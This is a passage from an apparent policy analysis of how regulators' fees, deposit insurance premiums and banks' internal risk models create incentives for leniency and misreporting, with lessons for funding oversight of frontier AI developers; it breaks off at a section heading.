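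Washington Mutual, which had about $300 billion in assets, was the largest payer of fees to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). Its fees provided 12% to 15% of the agency's revenue, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The agency's director, John Reich, called the company's chief executive "my largest constituent". Between 2004 and 2008, OTS examiners identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual, many of them in how it made and checked its mortgages. Their superiors repeatedly accepted the bank's promises to improve and took no formal enforcement action until 2008.

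The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) rated Washington Mutual 2 until February 2008, when it lowered the rating to 3. The FDIC, which would have to repay depositors if the bank failed, thought 3 was still too generous and pressed for a 4. The OTS resisted for months. It finally agreed on 18 September, a week before the bank became the largest to fail in American history.

A downgrade would have earned the OTS more money for as long as the bank survived, so the surcharge evidently wasn't enough to make the OTS strict. That doesn't prove that fear of losing fees made it lenient. Washington Mutual was profitable until late 2007, and examiners find it hard to insist on changes at a bank that is making money. Supervisors with other sources of income also missed the danger in mortgages. The FDIC's dissent is stronger evidence, because the FDIC had access to much of the same information but would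 bear the losses if the bank failed.

Countrywide, the largest US mortgage lender, shows how banks could shop for a supervisor. In March 2007 it gave up its national bank charter and became a thrift, which moved it from the OCC to the OTS. Former Countrywide executives told the *Washington Post* in 2008 that OTS officials had presented their agency as a more natural and less antagonistic regulator. The switch moved a major source of fees from the OCC to the OTS. Within sixteen months, Countrywide's losses forced its sale to Bank of America. Most of its risky lending predated the switch, so the OTS can hardly have caused the collapse, but it had agreed to supervise a very large and troubled lender that had reason to expect gentler treatment.

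In May 2008 an official at the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) helped IndyMac, a Californian thrift with about $32 billion in assets, to misreport its capital. IndyMac needed more capital to count as "well capitalised" at the end of March. Its parent company put in $18 million, and the OTS's regional director let the bank record the money as though it had arrived by 31 March. The Treasury's inspector general disclosed this in December 2008. The sum was less than 0.06% of the bank's assets, but without it IndyMac would have lost its "well capitalised" status and needed the FDIC's permission to take deposits through brokers, on which it relied heavily. The bank failed on 11 July, costing the deposit insurance fund more than $10 billion.

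IndyMac's supervisor knowingly approved backdated capital, which deceived everyone else who relied on the capital figure, including the insurer. The usual worry about misreporting is that a firm will deceive its supervisor, but here more frequent inspections by the same agency would not have helped because it already knew the truth. The inspector general later found backdated capital at other thrifts too.

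Congress abolished the OTS in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and the OCC took over its federal thrifts the following July. The act also made it harder for banks to escape a strict supervisor. A bank under a formal enforcement order generally may not change its charter unless the new supervisor has a plan to deal with the problem and the old one does not object. Banks can still switch before they receive such an order.

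### More money from a poor rating, or none at all

The OCC gains income from a poor rating if the bank stays and loses income if the bank leaves. Its own prices show which effect is larger. Suppose it is unsure whether to give the $100 billion bank a 2 or a 3. A 2 brings in $4.31 million a year, and a 3 brings in $6.46 million, but with some probability p the bank responds to the 3 by changing its charter at once. Over a single year, the 3 brings in more on average if

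(1 − p) × 6.46 > 4.31

which is true whenever p is below one in three. But a poor rating usually lasts only until the bank has fixed its problems, whereas a bank that leaves takes its fees with it for good. If the surcharge would last two years and the bank would otherwise stay for ten, the 3 costs the OCC money on average as soon as the chance of departure exceeds one in eleven.

For the trillion-dollar bank, a much smaller chance of departure makes the harsher rating unprofitable for the agency. The surcharge adds only $5.27 million to the bank's $41.42 million fee, so over ten years a 2.5% chance is enough. The $250 billion limit on the surcharge therefore weakens the agency's incentive to be strict with the banks whose departure would cost it the most.

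This calculation exaggerates both pressures because it ignores costs. A weak bank takes more work to supervise, which may use up the entire surcharge, and a bank that leaves no longer needs the agency's examiners. An agency that only wanted to balance its books would feel almost no pressure either way. But it can't cut staff and offices as quickly as it loses a fee, and officials may also care about the agency's size and standing.

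In *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*, Kisin and Manela tested the link between fees and leniency by looking at the bank sizes at which supervisors' fee rates suddenly change. In the OCC's 2026 schedule, for example, the half-yearly rate drops from $66 to $43 per extra million dollars of assets once a bank has $100 million. There is no reason for a bank's riskiness to change abruptly at the same size, so if its treatment changes there, the fee is the likely cause. Kisin and Manela found that banks that paid higher fees faced more lenient regulation, borrowed more relative to their capital and held riskier assets.

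This is stronger evidence than the history of the OTS because it separates the effect of fees from the other differences between large and small banks. But it mostly concerns banks near the bends, where an extra fee is tiny compared with the supervisor's budget. A payer that provides 15% of the budget could have a much greater effect, which this method can't measure.

Supervisors also appear to compete for banks through ratings. Marcelo Rezende, an economist at the Federal Reserve, found in a 2014 study that supervisors gave incoming banks better ratings than similar banks they already supervised. Nobody has shown that supervisors are similarly biased towards harsh ratings in order to collect surcharges, and the OCC's recent conduct suggests that it is not. In May the OCC (2026) welcomed the shift away from "process-heavy oversight", although fewer ratings of 3 would mean fewer surcharges.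 It has also just cut its fees because its surplus was too large, so it has little reason to seek more income.

Competition between supervisors is not always harmful. An agency that fears losing banks may answer questions faster, hire better examiners or charge less. The OCC's fee cuts are competition on price and don't require it to lower its standards. Its new fees for issuers of stablecoins, digital tokens backed by reserves of money and other safe assets, include a 35% discount on those reserves. The discount may attract issuers who could otherwise choose a state regulator, but it may also just reflect how little work it takes to examine Treasury bills. Outsiders also can't easily tell why a bank changes supervisors, since it could be looking for lower fees, better service or a more lenient rating.

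The evidence therefore suggests that the threat of banks leaving is the stronger pressure, especially when one bank provides a large share of the supervisor's budget. A surcharge can offset this pressure only if the surcharge is large for the biggest payers and they have no other supervisor to move to.

### One AI regulator, or several

A single national AI regulator with compulsory membership would stop developers from switching regulators, as Countrywide did by changing its charter. A developer that disliked its rating could not move to another agency and keep selling the same models in the United States. It could still lobby Congress to transfer supervision to another agency, or try to stay below the threshold for paying the levy. Both are slower and less certain than changing a charter, but a developer that supplied a fifth of the regulator's budget would have influence.

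Because departures would be less of a threat, the regulator's temptation to rate harshly would matter more. If five developers split the budget equally, and the regulator could add the OCC's 50% surcharge and keep the money, one poor rating would increase its income by 10%. The regulator could avoid this conflict of interest by using surcharges to reduce the whole industry's bills the next year. The other developers would then gain from a rival's poor rating but would have no say in it.

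New York's law avoids most of this because it recovers a fixed cost and has no surcharge. If a developer left the state, the remaining payers would have to make up the difference and could apply pressure by complaining to the legislature.

A developer also cannot escape New York's supervision by moving to a more lenient state, because the RAISE Act applies wherever a company is based. It would have to withdraw its frontier models from New York. If other states passed similar laws, a developer would owe fees in each of them. That might be wasteful, but it would not give states a reason to compete by being lenient.

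States could compete for AI developers' fees if Congress let developers satisfy every state's law by registering in a single state. Suppose registration cost $2 million a year and a state's AI office had a budget of $10 million. A state that attracted all five developers could fund its office entirely from their fees, while the other states would lose the income and the staff who understood the industry. New York's banking department lost fees this way in 2004, when JPMorgan Chase and HSBC exchanged their New York charters for national ones. That department was a predecessor of the one that will collect the AI levy.

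A law that let AI developers choose their regulator could borrow two protections from banking. One is the Dodd-Frank rule, extended so that a developer could not change regulators while it had a poor rating or an unresolved safety problem. The other is the rotation that Agarwal, Lucca and their colleagues studied, in which two agencies take turns examining the same firm. An agency that shielded its largest payer would then have to explain why the other agency kept giving that firm a worse rating. In banking, though, the researchers could compare thousands of institutions over many years. Examining five developers once a year would produce only 50 ratings in a decade, half from each agency, so a modest bias would be hard to distinguish from ordinary disagreement between examiners.

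## Deposit insurance premiums based on risk ratings

The FDIC insures deposits at American banks, normally up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, and charges the banks premiums to fund this insurance. Unlike the OCC, it therefore has expected losses that it can charge banks for. Its premiums depend partly on the same CAMELS ratings as the OCC's surcharge, but a poor rating can cost a large bank roughly fifteen times as much in premiums as in surcharges.

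### From one price to nine

For nearly 60 years every insured bank paid the same rate. The rate began at about 8.3 cents per $100 of deposits a year (8.3 basis points), and rebates often reduced it after 1950. A bank that took bigger risks kept the profits and paid no more for its insurance, while cautious banks helped cover its losses. Economists call this temptation to take risks moral hazard. *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC* (Garnett, Henry and colleagues, 2020) describes how bank failures drained the insurance fund in the 1980s, until Congress ordered the FDIC in 1991 to charge by risk. The new premiums began on 1 January 1993, a year ahead of the legal deadline, according to the FDIC's own history.

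The FDIC sorted banks into nine cells by their capital and their supervisors' opinion of them. The table shows each cell's annual premium from 1993 to 1995 and, as a percentage, the share of banks in that cell that failed within five years, based on data from 1985 to 2000.

| | CAMELS 1 or 2 | CAMELS 3 | CAMELS 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 23 bp (0.77%) | 26 bp (2.67%) | 29 bp (6.78%) |
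| Adequately capitalised | 26 bp (2.03%) | 29 bp (5.51%) | 30 bp (14.43%) |
| Less than adequately capitalised | 29 bp (2.30%) | 30 bp (7.10%) | 31 bp (28.84%) |

Some banks wanted the FDIC to use only objective figures. The FDIC decided that supervisors learned more about a bank's risk from their regular contact with it than anyone could from its financial reports. But it also kept the capital ratio, so that a weak bank could lower its premium by improving a number that both the bank and the FDIC could calculate.

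The cells ranked banks well, since failure rates rose with every step to the right or down. Banks in the worst cell failed 37 times as often as those in the best, but paid a premium only a third higher. If each failure cost the FDIC 10% of the bank's deposits, and failures were spread evenly over the five years, the FDIC would have needed to charge banks in the best cell about 1.5 basis points a year and those in the worst about 58 to cover its losses.

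The FDIC kept the range of premiums narrow for two reasons. It had to refill its fund, and since most banks were in the best cell, most of the money had to come from them. It also feared that a very high premium would cause an already weak bank to fail. Anyone insuring a struggling AI developer would face the same problem, because charging the full price for the risk may bring about the claim.

A 1996 law then barred the FDIC from charging well-capitalised, highly rated banks once its fund reached 1.25% of insured deposits. For about ten years, about 95% of banks paid nothing. By 2005, more than 1,100 new banks holding $262 billion in deposits had never paid a premium. A well-capitalised bank with a rating of 2, the rating Washington Mutual kept until 2008, could expand its riskiest lending throughout the housing boom without owing the FDIC anything extra.

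Congress lifted the ban in 2006. From 2007, banks in the best category paid 5 to 7 basis points and those in the worst paid 43. The financial crisis soon tested the new ranking. Garnett and colleagues report that 0.51% of banks in the safest quarter of the best category failed within five years, compared with 4.57% in that category's riskiest quarter and 60.6% in the worst category. The difference within the best category is better evidence for the ranking than the high failure rate in the worst, because supervisors considered all the banks in the best category sound, while a bank with too little capital and a rating of 4 or 5 is usually close to failure already. Yet premiums within the best category differed by at most 2 basis points, even though its riskiest quarter failed nine times as often as its safest.

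The FDIC at first set premiums for the best large banks using their CAMELS ratings and credit-rating agencies' ratings of their debt, although it had rejected private debt ratings in 1992, partly out of concern about the agencies' incentives. In 2009 it added financial ratios because the two sets of ratings had often failed to reflect a large bank's decline quickly enough.

### What a bank pays now

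Since 2011, a bank's premium has been based on its average total assets minus its average tangible equity, which is roughly everything it owes. The annual rates below took effect in January 2023 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2023). Some banks' rates then change slightly depending on how they fund themselves.

| Bank | Annual rate |
|---|---|
| Small, CAMELS 1 or 2 | 5 to 18 bp |
| Small, CAMELS 3 | 8 to 32 bp |
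| Small, CAMELS 4 or 5 | 18 to 32 bp |
| Large (generally $10 billion or more in assets) | 5 to 32 bp |

For small banks, the FDIC uses a statistical formula adopted in its *Assessments* (2016). The formula combines seven financial ratios with a weighted average of the six CAMELS component ratings. Capital and management count for 25% each, asset quality for 20%, and the other three for 10% each. The FDIC multiplies each measure by a fixed number and adds up the results. Here is the calculation for a hypothetical bank with $1 billion in assets and a rating of 2 on every component.

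| Measure | Bank's figure | Multiplier | Basis points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | | | 9.35 |
| Weighted CAMELS components | 2.0 | 1.519 | +3.04 |
| Capital, % of assets | 10 | −1.264 | −12.64 |
| Pre-tax profit, % of assets | 1.2 | −0.720 | −0.86 |
| Non-performing loans, % of assets | 0.8 | 0.942 | +0.75 |
| Repossessed property, % of assets | 0.1 | 0.533 | +0.05 |
| Deposits obtained through brokers | 0 | 0.264 | 0 |
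| Rapid asset growth | 0 | 0.061 | 0 |
| Loan mix index | 80 | 0.081 | +6.48 |
| Rate | | | 6.17 |

The loan mix index is higher for a bank that specialises in types of loan that have caused heavy losses in the past. In August 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations still based the index on loan losses from 2001 to 2014, with more weight on years when more small banks failed. Regulators can therefore use it to identify banks exposed to a repeat of the housing crash, but not banks exposed to a kind of lending that has yet to go wrong.

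If the bank has $100 million of tangible equity, it pays 6.17 basis points on $900 million, or about $556,000 a year. If examiners lowered the composite rating and every component to 3, the formula would give 7.69 basis points, but the minimum for a composite of 3 is 8, so the bank would pay $720,000. The extra $164,000 is nearly five times the OCC's surcharge on a bank of the same size and rating, but only 1.4% of the bank's $12 million pre-tax profit. With a composite of 4, the bank would pay at least $1.62 million, and the increase over a rating of 2 would equal about 9% of its profit.

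Most of the increase comes from the composite rating. If only Management fell to 3 and the composite stayed at 2, the bank would pay $34,000 more. If the examiner also lowered the composite to 3 because of Management, the minimum rate would apply and the bank would owe the full $164,000. The FFIEC's new rules should make that second downgrade rarer, but they do not by themselves change the FDIC's formula, in which Management still counts as much as Capital.

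For large banks the composite has no direct effect. The FDIC scores each one on its CAMELS components (30% of the total), its ability to withstand losses on its assets (50%) and its ability to withstand a loss of funding (20%). It multiplies the result by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2 that reflects how much a failure would cost the insurer, and it may adjust the final score by up to 15 points. The rate is

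5 + 27 × (1.4245 × (score/100)³ − 0.0385)

basis points, with a minimum of 5 and a maximum of 32. Because the score is cubed, each extra point costs a risky bank more than a safe one.

With a score of 50, a cost factor of 1 and a base of $90 billion, the $100 billion bank from the OCC example would pay 8.77 basis points, or about $79 million a year. If all its component ratings worsened from 2 to 3, its score would rise to 60, its rate to 12.27 basis points and its premium to about $110 million. The $31.5 million increase is about 3% of the $1 billion profit assumed earlier, compared with 0.2% for the OCC's surcharge. The bank's managers would notice that increase, but a risky business that earned an extra $100 million would still be worthwhile.

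The financial ratios also give banks a reason to adjust their accounts. The FDIC considered this in 2006, when it left loan-loss provisions (money a bank sets aside for loans it expects to go bad) out of its model. If large provisions had raised the premium, banks could have saved money by setting aside less. Non-performing loans remain in the formula, however, and a bank has some discretion over when to admit that a borrower is in trouble. If the $1 billion bank kept $10 million of bad loans out of that category, it would save about $85,000 a year.

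### Fair prices when banks know more than the insurer

A deposit insurer's job would be easier if banks told it how risky they were. Chan, Greenbaum and Thakor (1992) concluded in *Is Fairly Priced Deposit Insurance Possible?* that, in a competitive, deregulated banking industry, an insurer generally could not design its prices so that each bank would do so voluntarily.

Their model assumes that a bank knows its own risk but the insurer doesn't, and that the bank can take further risks the insurer can't see. It also assumes that competition has removed any special profit from holding deposits. The insurer offers a menu of premiums, each with a required level of capital, and wants every bank to choose the option meant for its level of risk. A fair premium equals the insurer's expected loss.

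A simplified example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. A safe bank and a risky bank each want to take $100 of deposits. The insurer expects to lose $0.10 on the safe bank and $0.50 on the risky one. If the insurer took their word, the risky bank would call itself safe and save $0.40. The insurer therefore offers a lower premium only to a bank that limits its deposits to $50 and replaces the rest with its owners' money. With that much capital, the expected losses fall to $0.01 for the safe bank and $0.11 for the risky one. The insurer charges $0.01 to a bank that accepts this condition and $0.50 to one that doesn't.

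The risky bank still gains $0.10 by lying, because it pays $0.01 for insurance worth $0.11. The condition doesn't discourage lying, because deposits earn no special profit and the owners get a normal return on the money they put in, so the bank loses nothing by having fewer deposits. To make honesty equally attractive, the insurer would have to charge risky banks less than their insurance is worth, and the price would no longer be fair.

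The result changes if deposits are profitable in themselves. Suppose each $100 of deposits earns a bank $0.60 more than it costs to attract and serve the depositors. The table shows what each bank gains after paying its premium, including the value of any underpriced insurance.

| | Tells the truth | Claims to be the other type |
|---|---|---|
| Risky bank, no profit on deposits | $0 | $0.10 |
| Safe bank, no profit on deposits | $0 | −$0.40 |
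| Risky bank, $0.60 profit on deposits | $0.60 | $0.40 |
| Safe bank, $0.60 profit on deposits | $0.30 | $0.20 |

Both banks now do better by telling the truth. If the risky bank lied, it would give up $0.30 of profit on deposits to gain $0.10 from underpriced insurance. Chan and colleagues therefore make an exception for subsidies linked to deposits. They make another for an insurer that minds risk less than anyone else in the economy. Banks would then value insurance at more than its fair price, so losing access to some of it would hurt them.

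Freixas and Rochet (1995), in *Fair pricing of deposit insurance*, replied that banks do have a real economic reason to manage deposits, which is enough to make fair pricing possible. But they also found that fair pricing is never desirable, because getting banks to reveal their risk is costly, as when the safe bank above gives up half its deposits. In their model, the best premiums leave some cross-subsidy from safe banks to risky ones, balancing the cost of that subsidy against the cost of sorting banks accurately. This gives some support to the FDIC's narrow range of prices, though for a different reason than the one the FDIC gave.

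Insurers struggle to price a bank's deposit insurance because outsiders can't value its private loans. In *Fairly Priced Deposit Insurance and Bank Charter Policy*, Craine (1995) would avoid this problem by changing what insured institutions may own. Craine argues that if institutions holding only publicly traded assets could also offer insured deposits, they would take over that business, because anyone can check the value and risk of their assets. Lenders with hard-to-value loans would have to raise uninsured funds from investors. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be to limit public insurance to activities whose risks an outsider can measure, which would exclude most of what worries people about frontier models.

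The most damaging criticism of the menu is that it works only if banks can be ranked from safe to risky. In *Deposit Insurance, Bank Incentives, and the Design of Regulatory Policy*, Kupiec and O'Brien (1998) simulated four banks that could not be ranked this way. They let each bank choose among three possible loans that differed in size, profit and risk, and assumed that raising money from new shareholders was expensive. When the insurer offered the four contracts that would have suited the banks if it had known each one's type, all four banks chose the contract meant for Bank A. When the researchers removed Bank A, two of the remaining three banks chose the contract meant for the other one.

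The best menu that no bank could exploit had only one option, which required every bank to hold capital of at least 35.1% of its risky assets and charged no premium. This was fair, because with that much capital the insurer faced no losses, but it didn't distinguish between the banks. It also reduced the total economic value of the four banks by 9% compared with an insurer that knew everything. Kupiec and O'Brien had also made the insurer's job unrealistically easy, since it knew all four sets of possible loans and only had to work out which bank had which.

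Other designs rely on conditions that would be especially costly for a risky bank. *Fairly priced deposit insurance under adverse selection* (2003) proposes full coverage for high-risk banks and only partial coverage for low-risk ones. Depositors at a safe bank would have less reason to mind partial coverage, but it could bring back the runs that deposit insurance is supposed to prevent. *Fairly Priced Deposit Insurance, Incentive Compatible Regulations, and Bank Asset Choices* (Yoon and Mazumdar, 1996) shows that fair pricing can work if the regulator can observe the interest rates banks charge on loans. In Marshall and Prescott's model, capital requirements alone do little to separate good banks from bad ones, but adding fines that depend on a bank's results makes them much easier to separate.

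An AI regulator could use the same principle without setting prices. For example, a developer that claimed its model was low-risk might have to give outside testers unlimited access to it. This would do little harm to an honest developer but could ruin a dishonest one. It would help only if the tests could detect the danger, so the regulator would still need a reliable way to measure risk.

### When honesty is the cheaper choice

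In practice insurers don't rely on clever menus. They ask banks for figures, check some of them and punish banks that lie. Suppose a firm saves s by understating its risk, the regulator detects this with probability p, and a firm that is caught pays f in total, including the money it should have paid originally. Lying brings an expected gain of s − p × f, and honesty brings zero. The firm is therefore better off telling the truth if

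s < p × f, or p > s/f

The $1 billion bank that hid $10 million of bad loans saved $85,000. If it must repay that amount and pay an equal fine, f is $170,000, and the regulator must catch more than half of such cases to deter lying. If the fine is instead nine times the saving, f is $850,000 and a detection rate just above 10% is enough. If the bank only has to repay what it owed, f equals s, and the bank can expect to gain by lying unless the regulator catches every case.

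A fixed fine that deters a small firm may not deter a large one. The $100 billion bank saves $31.5 million a year by keeping its ratings at 2 when they should be 3. If the penalty were repayment plus a $1 million fine, the detection rate would have to exceed 97% to make this unprofitable.

The same calculation applies to developer B in the New York example, which could save $900,000 by reporting itself as medium-sized. If B had to repay that sum plus a year of daily fines when caught, the state would need to detect the understatement more than 71% of the time to make it unprofitable. If the state can also charge the "amount equal to the assessments owed" as an additional penalty, being caught costs B another $2.6 million, and the required detection rate falls to 23%.

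Savings on premiums are often the smallest part of s, the amount a bank gains by lying. If hiding the bad loans also spared the $1 billion bank restrictions worth $1 million, it would gain $1.085 million. A total penalty of $850,000 could not deter it even if the regulator caught every case. The penalty also does little to deter a bank that expects to fail before anyone can collect it. And p, the chance of being caught, was effectively zero for IndyMac's backdated capital, because the supervisor that should have detected the backdating had approved it.

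A regulator that can't check every firm has reason to focus on those that report low risk. In the model in *Auditing and Bank Capital Regulation* (Prescott, 2004), banks that report low risk may hold less capital, and the regulator audits them more intensively than banks that report high risk. This is because a bank has no reason to exaggerate its risk, but may understate it to get the lower capital requirement. The same reasoning supports auditing AI developers that report reassuring test results, provided that the regulator also watches the developers that have admitted to a problem.

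### The dispute over uninsured deposits

The condition assumes that everyone agrees on the true figure, but in 2023 the FDIC and some banks disagreed about it. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank had failed that March, and the government decided to protect all their depositors, including those with balances above the insurance limit. The law required the FDIC to recover the cost from the banking industry. The Code of Federal Regulations' *12 CFR Part 327* sets out the resulting charge as a special assessment, separate from ordinary premiums.

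The FDIC based the charge on each bank's uninsured deposits on 31 December 2022, leaving out the first $5 billion. Banks with many uninsured depositors had arguably benefited most from the rescue. Because the date had passed, a bank could no longer reduce its bill by changing its deposits, but it could still amend its report. Each $10 billion removed from the reported figure would save a bank about $27 million over the eight quarters for which the FDIC planned to collect the charge.

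Several banks revised their reported uninsured deposits downward. In July 2023 the FDIC wrote to the industry that some banks were reporting these deposits incorrectly. Some had left out deposits for which they had pledged bonds or other assets as security, as banks often do for cities and states. Others had left out money that their own subsidiaries kept with them. The FDIC explained that collateral does not make a deposit insured, and told banks that had made these mistakes to correct their reports.

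The revisions seem to have affected every bank's bill. In May 2023 the FDIC proposed to recover $15.8 billion over eight quarters, at 3.13 basis points a quarter. By November its estimate of the loss had grown to $16.3 billion and the rate to 3.36. Those figures imply that the deposits subject to the charge had shrunk from about $6.31 trillion to $6.06 trillion, although both calculations used deposits on the same date. Amended reports presumably account for most of the difference. Without that shrinkage, the larger loss would have required a rate of only 3.23. A bank with $100 billion of chargeable deposits that never changed its report therefore faced about $10 million in extra charges over the eight quarters because the base was smaller.

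This does not show that the banks cheated. *Bank Financial Restatements and Market Discipline* (2018) reports that banks correct their accounts for reasons ranging from clerical errors to fraud. Little had depended on this figure before March 2023, so some banks may have calculated it carelessly and checked it properly only when it began to cost them money. But a bank that finds it has reported too much will correct the mistake at once, while a bank that has reported too little has no reason to look, so the total can fall by billions even if every correction is honest.

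The treatment of secured deposits was mainly a dispute over definitions. A city whose deposit is backed by bonds has less reason to join a run, so a bank could reasonably argue that the deposit shouldn't count towards a charge for rescuing frightened depositors. But that was an argument for changing the charging base, and the reporting instructions classified deposits by whether they were insured. A bank that left secured deposits out before the July letter could have honestly misread the instructions, but one that did so afterwards would have had a much weaker excuse. To prove evasion, the FDIC would have needed evidence that a bank knew the correct treatment and reported something else.

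The FDIC does not appear to have fined any bank over the revisions. It went ahead with the charge, and in December 2025 it cut the last quarterly rate to 2.97 basis points so that it would not collect more than the rescue had cost. Correcting the report and paying the difference was a reasonable outcome for a bank that had misread the instructions, but a bank that had deliberately understated its deposits would have paid only the amount it had tried to avoid, so f equalled s and it lost no money by trying.

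## Banks' own risk models under capital rules

The FDIC could in principle check a bank's uninsured deposits against its accounts. International capital rules allow large banks to calculate their own riskiness, which is much harder to check. A lower result lets a bank hold less capital. A capital requirement is not a levy, since the regulator collects no money, but a levy based on AI developers' own risk estimates would give them the same incentive to report low risk. Economists have studied in detail how banks responded to that incentive.

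The rules come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. A bank must fund a minimum share of its risk-weighted assets with its owners' money, which usually costs more than borrowing. It calculates risk-weighted assets by multiplying each loan by a weight. Under the committee's original rules, Basel I, a sound loan to a company had a weight of 100%, however safe the borrower. Basel II, which the committee proposed in 2004, let banks with approved models calculate the weight from their own estimates, the most important being the probability that the borrower will default.

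*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) gives an example in which lowering a typical loan's estimated probability of default from 1.5% to 0.8% cuts its risk weight from 90% to 75%. If a bank had $10 billion of such loans and needed capital equal to 8% of risk-weighted assets, its requirement would fall from $720 million to $600 million. If capital cost the bank 5 percentage points a year more than borrowing, it would save $6 million a year, nearly three times what a CAMELS rating of 3 would add to a $100 billion bank's OCC fees.

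### Trading losses that banks did not predict

For its trading business, a bank reports its value-at-risk, the loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. The rules scale this figure up from one day to ten and multiply the result by at least 3. A bank with a daily value-at-risk of $50 million therefore needs at least about $474 million of capital.

If the model is accurate, losses should exceed the reported figure about 0.63 times in a quarter of 63 trading days. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted how often this happened in 497 quarterly observations from 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. The average was 0.54 times per quarter, close to the expected rate, but it rose from 0.09 in 2002 to 2006 to 1.52 in 2007 to 2009.

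A drop of one standard deviation in a bank's equity, roughly from 6.3% to 3.9% of its assets, was followed by 1.17 extra violations in the next quarter. The researchers estimate that such a bank understated its value-at-risk by about 20%. The average trading requirement for these banks in 2008 was $1.67 billion, and a fifth of that is about $330 million.

Riskier trading alone can't explain this result, because a bank that trades more aggressively should report a higher value-at-risk, and its losses should still exceed that figure on one day in a hundred. The researchers also compared each bank with its own average, to remove lasting differences in modelling skill, and controlled for shocks that hit every bank in the same quarter.

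Some banks' models could still have got worse just as their capital fell, for example because the banks were unprepared for the crisis. To test this, Begley and colleagues used the penalties for violations. A bank with up to four violations in a year is in the "green zone" and keeps the multiplier of 3. With five to nine, it enters the "yellow zone", where regulators scrutinise its model and the multiplier rises. At ten, it enters the "red zone" and the multiplier becomes 4. A bank that has had four violations in three quarters will probably enter the yellow zone anyway, so it has less to lose from another. Banks in that position averaged 2.38 violations in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks that could expect to stay in the green zone. When the researchers repeated the test with artificial boundaries, they found no meaningful effect.

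This test is weaker than it looks, because only 24 observations fell in the yellow group. A bank with a bad model would also tend to have many violations in both periods, although the link with capital survived when the researchers controlled for past violations. The study's main limitation is that its results come from the crisis. When the researchers excluded mid-2007 to the end of 2009 and allowed for differences between banks and quarters, the effect of capital was indistinguishable from zero. The very low number of violations before 2007 suggests that, if anything, banks then overstated their trading risk.

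The researchers also could not inspect the models, but they found that a bank's reported value-at-risk responded less to recent market volatility when its capital was low. This is what one would expect if the bank was choosing convenient assumptions.

### Different estimates for the same loan

*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) compares the risk estimates that different banks gave regulators for the same borrower at the same time. Several banks often share a large corporate loan, and since 2009 American regulators have collected the largest banks' risk estimates for such loans every quarter. The 2014 version of the study covers 15 banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. On average, one bank's estimated probability of default was 25% below the median estimate for the same loan, and another's was 69% above it.

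Banks with less capital reported lower risk. If a bank's capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its estimate of a borrower's probability of default was about 0.07 percentage points lower. Across whole loan portfolios, the gap between the estimates of low-capital and high-capital banks was as large as one percentage point, which could change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by a third.

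A probability of default should depend on the borrower, not the bank estimating it, so comparing estimates for the same borrower removes most real differences between banks. Incompetence would produce errors in both directions. The pattern also held within individual banks as their capital ratios changed, which suggests that it doesn't arise simply because low-capital banks are more relaxed about risk. The effect was, if anything, larger among banks that had arranged the loan themselves. These banks had less freedom to choose their loans, so the effect is unlikely to come from banks joining only the loans that they honestly considered safer than others did.

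Banks also understated risk most on large and risky loans, where doing so helped them most, and on loans to private companies, which outsiders were least able to check. Low-capital banks' risk estimates also explained less of the variation in the interest rates they charged, which suggests that these banks set prices using information they left out of their reports. The interest-rate test covers only eight banks.

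The study can't show whose estimates were right, because it doesn't compare them with actual defaults. On average, only 2.4 of the reporting banks shared each loan, so the median was often the midpoint between two banks' estimates. If one bank reports 0.8% and the other 1.5%, the median is 1.15%, and the first could be too optimistic or the second too cautious. Some of the banks were also in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet determine their capital requirements, so they had reason to develop favourable models but nothing to gain from them immediately.

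Banks can also differ for good reasons in how much they expect to lose after a default, since some are better at recovering money. In an earlier Federal Reserve study of shared loans, Simon Firestone and Marcelo Rezende estimated that the bank with the highest loss estimates would need twice as much capital as the one with the lowest, for the same portfolio. They noted that this need not mean any bank's estimates were biased. Plosser and Santos found no link between banks' loss estimates and their capital. This makes their result for default probabilities more convincing, because general optimism among low-capital banks should have lowered both estimates.

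### German loans under banks' own models

After Germany introduced Basel II in 2007, supervisors approved banks' own risk models one portfolio at a time. A bank that chose to use its own models therefore had some loans under them and others still under the standard rules. *The Limits of Model‐Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) compares the two groups using detailed loan records.

In a summary for the Cato Institute, a think tank, the researchers reported that banks gave lower probabilities of default for loans assessed with their own models, but that those loans defaulted more often and lost more money. Banks also charged higher interest on them, so they apparently knew the loans were riskier. An earlier version of *The limits of model-based regulation* found that the banks' estimates were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The cut from 1.5% to 0.8% in the example above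 is within that range.

An unexpected recession probably doesn't explain the gap between the two groups of loans. It could make even an unbiased model underestimate risk, but it would affect both groups, and the gap appeared in every year until the data ended in 2012. Differences between borrowers can't explain the gap either, because the researchers also compared loans to the same firm in the same year. The loans under banks' own models still had lower reported risk, larger errors and higher interest rates.

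Unlike Plosser and Santos, Behn and colleagues could compare the estimates with actual defaults, but they could not show who chose the assumptions that made loans look safer, or whether the supervisors who approved the models should have noticed. Portfolios were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so loans that switched early may have differed in ways the comparison did not account for. Interest rates also depend on collateral and the borrower's bargaining power, not only on the chance of default.

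The models also affected competition, because they were expensive to develop and mainly large banks adopted them. Those banks' capital requirements fell, and their lending grew by about 9% relative to banks that kept the standard rules.

### Did the weakest banks understate most?

Two of the studies found that banks with little capital understated their risk most. Begley and colleagues found this mainly during the crisis, with the largest effect in the quarter after Lehman Brothers collapsed. Plosser and Santos found it in the calmer years that followed. Behn and colleagues found more underreporting at German banks that gained more from it. A shortage of capital is only one reason a bank might gain more, and the German results suggest that the problem isn't limited to weak banks or bad years.

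Weak banks have more reason to understate their risk because raising capital is most expensive for them (s is high in the condition for honest reporting) and they discount the penalty (f), which comes later, if at all. A levy based on AI developers' own risk estimates would have the same weakness. The estimates would be least reliable from a developer that was running out of money, which might also be the most tempted to cut spending on safety.

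### Comparisons and penalties

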